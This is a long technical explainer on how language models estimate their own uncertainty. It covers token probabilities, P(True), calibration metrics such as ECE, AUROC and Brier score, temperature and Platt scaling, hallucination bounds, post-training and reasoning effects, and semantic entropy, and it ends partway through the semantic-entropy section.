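# Trained and inferred uncertainty in language models: how well models know what they do not know

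## What does it mean for a language model to know what it does not know?

Uncertainty estimation for language models means measuring how likely a model's answer is to be right. A language model will write a fluent answer to almost any question, even when it has no reliable information, so a reader who sees only the text has little evidence of whether the answer is right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) attributes fabricated facts to training that always requires an answer, whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge.

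Researchers measure uncertainty in two ways. Some train the model, or a small component added to it, to output a probability of being correct, called trained confidence. Others leave the model unchanged and compute a score, called inferred confidence, from the probabilities of its output words or from the agreement among its answers to a repeated question. Stated confidence is any probability or degree of certainty that the model writes in its answer ("I am 80% sure"), whether or not anyone trained the model to write it.

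In this literature, a model knows what it does not know if some number obtained from it is high on the questions it answers correctly and low on the others. Ideally, that number equals the chance that the answer is correct. Knowing in this sense need not involve inner awareness. Much of the confusion in the field arises because several different numbers are called "uncertainty".

### Text as a probability distribution

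A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It first computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for each token k in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To write an answer, a program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call this sampling. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

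p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · p(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) · …

Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much they vary. The program divides every logit by T before applying the softmax. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and as T grows, the probabilities of all tokens become more equal. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature always raises the entropy (a measure of spread) of a single distribution of this kind, but they dispute the common claim that it makes whole generated texts more diverse.

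*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which gives a base model. They then adapt the base model through post-training, which uses supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to shape its behaviour with examples, preferences or rewards.

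A next-token probability is primarily a prediction about text, and text often repeats common mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish two ways a model's probabilities can match frequencies: tokens can appear as often as the model predicts, or its answers to questions can be correct as often as its probabilities imply. Citing earlier work, they report that base models do fairly well on both measures, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before the answer may weaken the match.

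### Four quantities under one name

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Kazakhstan, and it answers "Astana" in 70% of samples and "Almaty", the former capital, in the other 30%. At least four things about this situation could be called the model's uncertainty.

One is the chance that a given answer is correct. It depends on both the question and the answer, so "Astana" and "Almaty" should receive different values. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call a model's estimate of this chance P(True). They obtain it by showing the model a proposed answer and reading the probability it assigns to that answer being true.

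Another is the spread of the model's own answers. It belongs to the question alone, and is the same whichever city the user happens to be told. The usual measure is the entropy of the distribution over answers:

U(x) = −Σₛ p(s | x) log p(s | x)

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, reserve "uncertainty" for U(x) and "confidence" for a score C(x, s) that depends on the particular answer. The simplest such score is the product p(s | x) above. They found that a confidence score predicted whether a given response was correct more reliably than the spread did. However, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that much of the literature treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as interchangeable, and it does the same.

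Before it produces any answer, a model can also estimate its chance of answering correctly. Kadavath and colleagues call this separate estimate P(IK), for "I know", and define its true value as the fraction of samples at temperature 1 that are correct, which is 0.7 in the Kazakhstan example. They note that P(True) is about the world (is Astana the capital?), whereas P(IK) is about the model (will it come up with the capital?). Training a model to respect this distinction is hard, because a model that learns to predict P(IK) may be learning how hard a question is for anyone.

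Last comes the decision whether to answer at all. Declining to answer, or abstention, is an action, and the right choice depends on the stakes as well as on any probability. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and silence earns nothing, then answering with a chance c of being right pays c − k(1 − c) on average, which is positive only when

c > k / (1 + k)

With k = 3, the cutoff is 0.75. Two systems with identical knowledge can therefore both be right to abstain at very different rates.

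The spread of a model's answers comes apart from its chance of being correct whenever the model is consistently wrong. Yax and colleagues make the comparison exact for multiple-choice questions. Their measure of accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Their measure of consistency is

Con = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy over the M options, so that 0 stands for an even spread and 1 for all the probability on a single option. Take four options and a model that puts 0.97 on one of them and 0.01 on each of the rest. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is correct, its accuracy is 0.97; if another option is correct, its accuracy is 0.01, and the consistency is still 0.88. Nothing in the shape of the distribution separates the two cases. A wrong answer that a model gives consistently and with high probability is a confident error,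 and it is the hardest kind to catch from the output alone.

The main families of methods line up with the four quantities roughly as follows.

| Quantity | Belongs to | Methods that target it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given answer is correct | A question and an answer | Token probability of the answer; asking the model whether its answer is true; confidence stated along with the answer; classifiers trained on graded answers |
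| Spread of the model's answers | A question and a model | Entropy over sampled answers; semantic entropy, which first groups answers by meaning |
| Chance of answering correctly, judged beforehand | A question and a model | Small classifiers (probes) trained on the model's internal activations before it answers; confidence requested before the answer |
| Whether to answer | A question, a model and the costs of error and silence | Cutoffs applied to any of the scores above; training to write "I don't know" |

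A method meant to estimate whether an answer is correct may compute something else. The probability p(s | x) is the chance that the model would write the same words again, so it estimates correctness only if the answers the model is more likely to write are also more likely to be correct. Agreement among repeated answers relies on the same assumption. Training on graded examples (questions with the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong) adds outside information about which answers are correct.

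Experiments can compare several of these estimates for the same answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave short answers to trivia questions and stated a confidence in each answer. In a second call, the model gave P(True) for that fixed answer. In three further calls, it answered the question again, and the share of these new answers that matched the original served as a support score. All three numbers lie between 0 and 1, but only measurement can show whether any of them is a probability of being right.

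### Calibration, discrimination and scoring

Write c for the confidence attached to an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated if, among all answers that receive confidence p, a fraction p are right:

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. No finite test can check the condition at every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

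ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of the n answers that fall into bin m. Researchers choose how many bins to use and how to draw them. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Such choices can change which method scores best, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

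Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(cᵢ > cⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0) + ½ P(cᵢ = cⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence doesn't change it, and the scores don't have to be probabilities.

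The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

A constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The Brier score belongs to a class of measures called proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The proof takes one line. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecaster reports c, the expected score is

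q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only at c = q. The logarithmic score, −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also minimized in expectation only at c = q, but its penalty for a confident error is much larger and grows without limit as c approaches 1. The absolute difference |c − Y| is a plausible measure but not a proper one. Its expected penalty is q + c(1 − 2q), so a forecaster with q = 0.6 does best by reporting 1. Whether a score is proper matters a good deal when it is used as a reward in training.

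### Two estimators and ten answers

Neither calibration nor ranking is enough alone. For example, a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. Estimator A assigns a confidence of 0.60 to all ten. Estimator B assigns 0.99 to each right answer and 0.92 to each wrong one.

Estimator A gives every answer 60% confidence and 60% of the answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Estimator B ranks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. With ten bins of equal width, all its scores fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.962 and the accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.362. With 15 bins, its two scores fall into different bins and the ECE becomes 0.374. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.92² = 0.339, which is worse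 than estimator A's.

Now suppose that each wrong answer loses three points, so that the cutoff for answering is 0.75. A system that applies this cutoff to estimator A's values answers none of the ten questions and scores 0. With estimator B, it answers all ten and does worse, scoring 6 − 12 = −6. Yet estimator B's values are enough for a perfect result, because a cutoff of 0.95 would let through the six right answers and block the four wrong ones.

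The Brier score can be split so as to show what each estimator lacks. Lin, Lan and colleagues cite a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the average squared gap between a confidence value and the accuracy of the answers that receive it, so a low value is good, contrary to the word's usual sense. Resolution is the average squared gap between those accuracies and the overall accuracy. The data fix the base-rate term, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Estimator A has a reliability and a resolution of 0. Estimator B has a reliability of 0.339 and a resolution of 0.24, the highest possible here. Correcting its reliability would reduce its Brier score to zero.

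Two standard corrections attempt this. Both leave the model alone and adjust its confidence afterwards, using a held-out set of graded examples. Platt scaling converts the confidence into a logit, z = log(c / (1 − c)), and fits two numbers, a slope a and an offset b:

c′ = σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Temperature scaling fits only one number, T. For a choice among several options, the new confidence is the largest entry of softmax(z / T). In the two-way case of right against wrong, this reduces to c′ = σ(z / T). The operation is the same as temperature in sampling, but temperature scaling sets T by minimising the logarithmic score on a calibration set. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% on a dataset of 100 classes.

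Temperature scaling, however, can never bring estimator B's score of 0.92 below 0.5, the line between "wrong" and "right", because it never changes which option has the highest score. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property, which is useful in a classifier because it keeps accuracy the same. The temperature that best fits the ten labels is about 3.8, and it turns 0.99 and 0.92 into 0.77 and 0.65. Platt scaling can move the dividing line because it has an offset. For instance, a slope of 5 and an offset of −17.6 turn the same two scores into 0.995 and 0.005.

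| Estimator | Confidence, right / wrong answers | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.34 |
| B, temperature scaling | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B, Platt scaling | 0.995 / 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | below 0.001 |

In the third row, temperature scaling improves estimator B's Brier score but raises its ECE, because the two confidence scores now fall in different bins and errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. This is one reason to distrust an ECE reported alone.

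No correction of this kind helps estimator A, because it assigns 0.60 to every answer. Any function of a constant is a constant, and 0.60 is already the best one. Improving the estimator would require new information about the individual answers.

Real models can behave much like estimator A. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how confident six models said they were when judging the age of a text's author. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points, so it carried almost no information about which judgements were right. Across the models, a confidence value predicted which model had produced it far better than whether the answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did worse than a constant in one respect, since their confidence tended to be higher when they were wrong. A Platt fit with a negative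 slope could in principle make even that confidence useful, provided that the inverted pattern held on new questions. Every correction described here similarly depends on the fitted pattern holding on new questions. Fitting a and b to ten answers, as above, only demonstrates the algebra. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the later questions come from the same distribution, but a user's next question may well come from a different one.

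### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model's answers can also vary because a question has more than one acceptable answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is a fair answer. A model that knows this may answer "2017" half the time and "2018" the other half. A model could produce the same split on a question with only one correct answer if it had no idea which of two years was right.

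Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More training data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but neither will make an ambiguous question clear. An ambiguous question is a reason to ask what the user meant, while a gap in knowledge is a reason to look the fact up or to abstain.

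There is an exact way to separate them, given many models in place of one. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and imagine a collection of models that all fit the training data, weighted by how plausible each is. Then

H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that remains within each model. The last term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the answer y and the parameters, which measures how much the models' predictions differ. If every model in the collection gives equal probability to 2017 and 2018, their predictions are the same and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the models put all their probability on 2017 and the other half on 2018, the average prediction is still an even split, but all the uncertainty is epistemic.

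A deployed language model has a single set of parameters. Lin, Lan and colleagues explain that this sets the disagreement term to zero, so the formula counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it is clearly due to missing knowledge. The entropy of one model's answers therefore cannot distinguish an ambiguous question from an unfamiliar one. The model's internal activations may still contain this information. Lin, Lan and colleagues cite work in which small probes on those activations separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could.

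Ambiguity also affects grading. Every metric above depends on labeling answers right or wrong, and an answer key that lists only one acceptable answer will mark a good alternative as wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* checked the grading of 100 trivia questions and found that automatic matching had wrongly failed four of DeepSeek Flash's answers and three of Claude Sonnet 5's. It also dropped one question, on the origin of French fries, because the answer was too disputed. These changes raised the models' accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 and from 0.88 to 0.919, respectively. A grading error of that size can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident by four or five percentage points.

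## What do the probabilities of the output words tell us?

The easiest way to infer a model's confidence is from the probabilities of the tokens it writes. This requires no graded examples or repeated answers, only access to the probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Whether those probabilities also estimate the chance that the answer is right depends heavily on the answer's form.

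### Multiple-choice questions

Output probabilities work best as a measure of confidence when the whole answer is one token. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt labels the options with letters and the model answers with one letter. A program reads the probabilities of the letters, rescales them to sum to one and takes the largest as the confidence in the chosen option. Kadavath and colleagues did this with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, even on logic puzzles that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

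The format of the question strongly affected calibration. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter. It was also worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that answer too rarely. Probabilities over a fixed list must sum to one, so they compare the options with each other. A model can make that comparison well and still be poor at judging whether any single option is true.

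### One answer in several wordings

Free text has no fixed list of options, and a model can express the same answer in many ways. Return to the model that favours Astana over Almaty by 70% to 30% as the capital of Kazakhstan. Suppose that it replies with the bare name half the time and with a full sentence the other half, and count each city as one token. In the table, the product is the probability of the complete answer:

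| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The capital is Astana | 0.5, 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Almaty | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The capital is Almaty | 0.5, 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The model gives Astana a probability of 0.70, split evenly between two wordings, so the product of the word probabilities is only 0.35 for each. If the same 0.70 were split evenly among more wordings, each product would be lower, although the model would be just as sure of the city. The product therefore partly measures uncertainty about phrasing, which is irrelevant to whether the answer is true.

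The product also shrinks with every added token, so researchers often normalise for length. The usual measure is perplexity, where N is the number of tokens:

PPL(s) = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁))

Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, shown in the table. Some researchers use the arithmetic mean instead. Both means remove the penalty for length, but they raise the score of any answer padded with predictable words. In the table, the wrong sentence "The capital is Almaty" outscores the correct single word "Astana" on either mean. Adding up the products for all wordings of an answer would recover the 0.70, but that requires knowing which strings mean the same thing.

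Kadavath and colleagues ran into both problems. They averaged the log probability over tokens because harder programming tasks need longer solutions, so a sum would have confounded length with difficulty. They also estimated the entropy of each model's answers from 200 samples per question, using the probabilities of complete answers. On programming tasks, this entropy predicted success less well for larger models because they wrote a greater variety of correct programs.

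*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of the two formats. The study used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and a version without the options, in which models wrote their own answers and a stronger model graded them. Across the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models and Mistral 7B, the probability of the chosen letter tended to separate right from wrong answers better as the models became more accurate. On the open version, perplexity was generally a poor predictor of correctness and did not improve with the models' accuracy. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how well any current system scores. But free text can word the same answer in many ways, and probability is still split among those wordings as models improve.

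### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True) avoids the problem of wordings by turning any answer into a multiple-choice question. The new prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the score comes from the probabilities of the two letters:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

"Astana" and "The capital is Astana" can now both score 0.70, because the score no longer depends on how likely the model was to choose either wording.

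In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, these scores worked better for ranking answers than as probabilities. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But without examples in the prompt, calibration was poor, and typical scores were close to 0.5. Adding 20 solved examples mostly corrected the calibration but improved the AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped on short-answer tasks, though less on long solutions. Models of every size judged smaller models' answers better than their own. One likely reason is that a model generates its own mistakes because they are plausible to it.

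Those base models had no explicit sign of who had written the proposed answer, but a chat model's conversation format marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic cause of miscalibration in chat models. If P(True) for the same answer changes with who appears to have written it, then it partly measures the model's commitment to the answer rather than the chance that the answer is correct.

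### Why pretraining favours calibration

It's not obvious why a network trained to predict text should produce calibrated probabilities at all. Part of the explanation is the training loss. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score applied to text. If p is the true distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model's, then

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p̂)

where the average runs over texts x drawn from p. The entropy H(p) is fixed, and the divergence KL(p ‖ p̂) is zero only when p̂ = p. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule. No real model reaches p̂ = p, however, so this alone doesn't show that an imperfect model will be calibrated.

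Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can be far from perfect and still be calibrated in a limited sense.

1. Fix a cutoff t and let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above t. They set t = 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but false texts.
2. Compare p̂(A), the share of the model's own output that falls in A, with p(A), the share of training text that does. The miscalibration at this cutoff is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.
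3. Multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, leave the others alone, and rescale so that the total is one again.
4. The loss of the altered model is L(s) = L(p̂) − p(A) log s + log(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)).
5. The derivative of this loss at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), whose magnitude is exactly δ.
6. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss. Training that has settled at a minimum, in a network flexible enough to imitate this rescaling, should therefore leave δ close to zero.

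Suppose, for example, that 70% of the model's output falls in A but only 60% of the training text does. The best factor is s ≈ 0.64, which lowers the model's share to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per text. The model can make this gain without learning any new facts, by uniformly reducing its confidence.

The conclusion is weaker than it may appear because it covers a single cutoff, whereas ECE accounts for every level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues also point out that even a model that gives all texts equal probability has δ = 0. The match is also with the training text, including any mistakes in it.

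Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from strings to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, across all wordings, but is right on only 60% of such questions, it could lower its loss by making every wording of that meaning less likely. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds such adjustments, and support the assumption with partial proofs and experiments. To make the adjustment from the first word onward, a model must in effect already be able to predict which meaning its answer will have.

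Their experiments support this for direct answers. They sampled 50 responses per question from models of the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, grouped the responses by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated, including the small ones, and answering in a word or a sentence made little difference. So a base model's probabilities can indicate how likely its answer is to be correct, even when the probability of any one wording does not.

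### Calibrated models still produce falsehoods

A calibrated model can be wrong often. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often a model that generates text without a prompt will state falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The proof rests on these assumptions:

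- Each training document states at most one such fact, and everything it states is true.
- The documents are independent draws from a distribution that does not change.
- False statements of the same type greatly outnumber true ones, so that the ratio of true to false is at most e⁻ˢ for some large s.
- After training, every statement absent from the data is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in text. A looser version of the bound relaxes this condition.

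Let MF be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents, n. With probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of training data,

rate of falsehoods ≥ MF − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε) / n)

The first term comes from an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. It uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to statements missing from its training data. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

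With a million documents, one true statement for every million false ones and ε = 0.01, the correction terms add up to less than 0.007. If half of those documents each state a fact that appears in no other document, a perfectly calibrated model will produce falsehoods at least 49% of the time.

In this theorem, calibration compares how often the model states a fact with how often that fact occurs in natural text. It does not directly compare confidence with accuracy on questions. Kalai and Vempala define it over facts because calibration over tokens guarantees little. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated over tokens but wrote mostly gibberish. The theorem's bound does not explain why models make errors on arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that the training data repeat many times.

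Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions with prompts and to models that can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They argue that this doesn't mean all language models must hallucinate. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text.

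A model can assign low probability to the falsehoods that the theorem predicts it will write. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 0.003, and a program could use that low probability to recognise the model's answer as a guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, it gave three different wrong dates. However, post-training can make a model concentrate its probability on one wrong answer.

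### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning replaces cross-entropy with a reward, and an ordinary reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose that "Astana" has a 0.7 chance of being right and "Almaty" 0.3, and that a right answer earns one point. A model that writes "Astana" with probability π earns, on average,

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

which is highest at π = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model to write its best guess every time, and the output probability stops recording how good the guess is. Tests that give no credit for declining to answer add to the pressure to guess.

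The best-known demonstration is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they no longer did after reinforcement learning. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three tests. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 0.97 to 0.80. The training had exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this kind of adjustment couldn't repair.

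More recent measurements show the same change in free text. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took answers written by post-trained models and computed the average token probability of each answer twice, once with the model that wrote it and once with the base model it was made from. Both models score the same answers, so the accuracy is the same and only the confidence differs. The table gives the ECE for TriviaQA and for Natural Questions, a harder set of questions drawn from search queries.

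| Model that wrote the answers | Questions | Its own token probabilities | Its own P(True) | Base model's token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Olmo2 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
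| | Natural Questions | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The base model's probabilities are better calibrated in every row, but on Natural Questions they are still off by 23 to 32 percentage points. Whether a base model is calibrated therefore depends on the questions and scores used. P(True) does not reliably fix the problem, since it did worse than the token probabilities for Llama on TriviaQA. When Tan and colleagues applied temperature scaling fitted to graded answers, the ECE on Natural Questions fell to between 0.05 and 0.13. Much of the error is therefore general overconfidence that labelled data can correct.

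Studies disagree about which part of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, again using the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. The base model and a version trained only by supervised fine-tuning, which also uses cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version further trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This result fits their theory. But Tan and colleagues found that several different post-training methods all harmed the calibration of Olmo2, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites earlier work that identifies instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning, as a main cause. The studies use different scores, which may account for some of the disagreement. Also, a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy favours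 calibration only on the training data, and examples of good replies to instructions differ from trivia questions.

These comparisons require both the base model and the finished one. Developers rarely release the base versions of their largest commercial models, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparisons on those models.

### Answers that follow reasoning

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. This changes what the probability of the answer tokens measures. Let r stand for the reasoning. The chance that the model gives answer a to question x is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

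p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

A program that reads the probabilities of the answer tokens measures only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. If that reasoning concludes that the capital is Almaty, the answer will almost certainly be "Almaty". In the Kazakhstan example, 70% of runs might reason their way to Astana and 30% to Almaty, with an answer probability near 1 in every run. The model's uncertainty now lies in which reasoning it writes. Multiplying in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens wouldn't recover that uncertainty, because over hundreds of tokens the product mostly reflects choices of wording.

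Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning, and in *The Cost of Reasoning* they measured it in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. The probability it gave to 3 rose sharply as its reasoning approached that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered directly.

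They tested models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families on four sets of questions, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made scores based on answer tokens, including sequence probability and perplexity, worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The decline was larger in a Qwen model trained to reason than in its counterpart that answered directly. The length of the reasoning does not explain the decline, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. Experiments that masked parts of the reasoning were consistent with their explanation. P(True) gave mixed results, while agreement among repeated answers did not get worse as a measure and often improved.

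Welch and colleagues did not test text-only models, but nothing in the mechanism depends on images. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) offers indirect evidence that it also applies to text. The experimenters had five reasoning models give a trial answer at each step of their reasoning, and noted when it first matched the final answer. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. By the time such a model writes its official answer, it has often spent about half of its reasoning rechecking and rephrasing a conclusion it had already reached.

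Reasoning can also make a model underconfident when confidence is measured as the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models that reasoned before answering grade-school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up well under 100% of the samples. Within any single run, the answer tokens could still have had a probability close to 1.

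## What does agreement among repeated answers measure, and which errors does it miss?

Repeated sampling estimates the total probability a model gives to an answer across all its possible wordings, which are too many to list. A researcher asks the same question several times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and counts the replies in each group. A model that gives Astana a 70% probability and Almaty 30% will name Astana in about 70% of its replies, however it words them. The method needs only the text of the replies, so it works with services that don't provide token probabilities.

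Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a method for raising accuracy in which a model reasons through a problem several times and a program returns the most common final answer. The share of runs that give that answer, called its sampling agreement, can also serve as inferred confidence. Both uses assume that the right answer recurs across runs while wrong answers vary. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of runs and each of six wrong answers in 10%, a vote over enough runs will pick the right one. But if a single wrong answer takes the other 60%, extra runs make the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

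### Semantic entropy, step by step

A program can match numbers or option letters exactly, but free text calls for a judgement about meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the spread of a model's answers after that judgement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this procedure:

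1. Sample M answers to the question. They took ten at temperature 1, excluding very unlikely tokens, plus one at temperature 0.1 to serve as the model's main answer for grading.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. A language model judges whether each of the two answers entails the other, given the question. If both do, the answer joins the group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
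3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c. If token probabilities are available, add up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in the group and rescale so that the groups sum to one. If not, use the group's share of the M answers. This second version is discrete semantic entropy.
4. Compute the entropy over groups, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

Step 2 includes the question because "Astana" alone entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" it means the same as "The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana." Entailment has to hold in both directions because "Astana" entails "a city in Kazakhstan", but not the reverse.

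Suppose that ten answers split into seven for Astana, two for Almaty and one for Shymkent, another large city. With the discrete version,

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers used different words, a count of exact strings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. It would give the same value if the model had named ten different cities.

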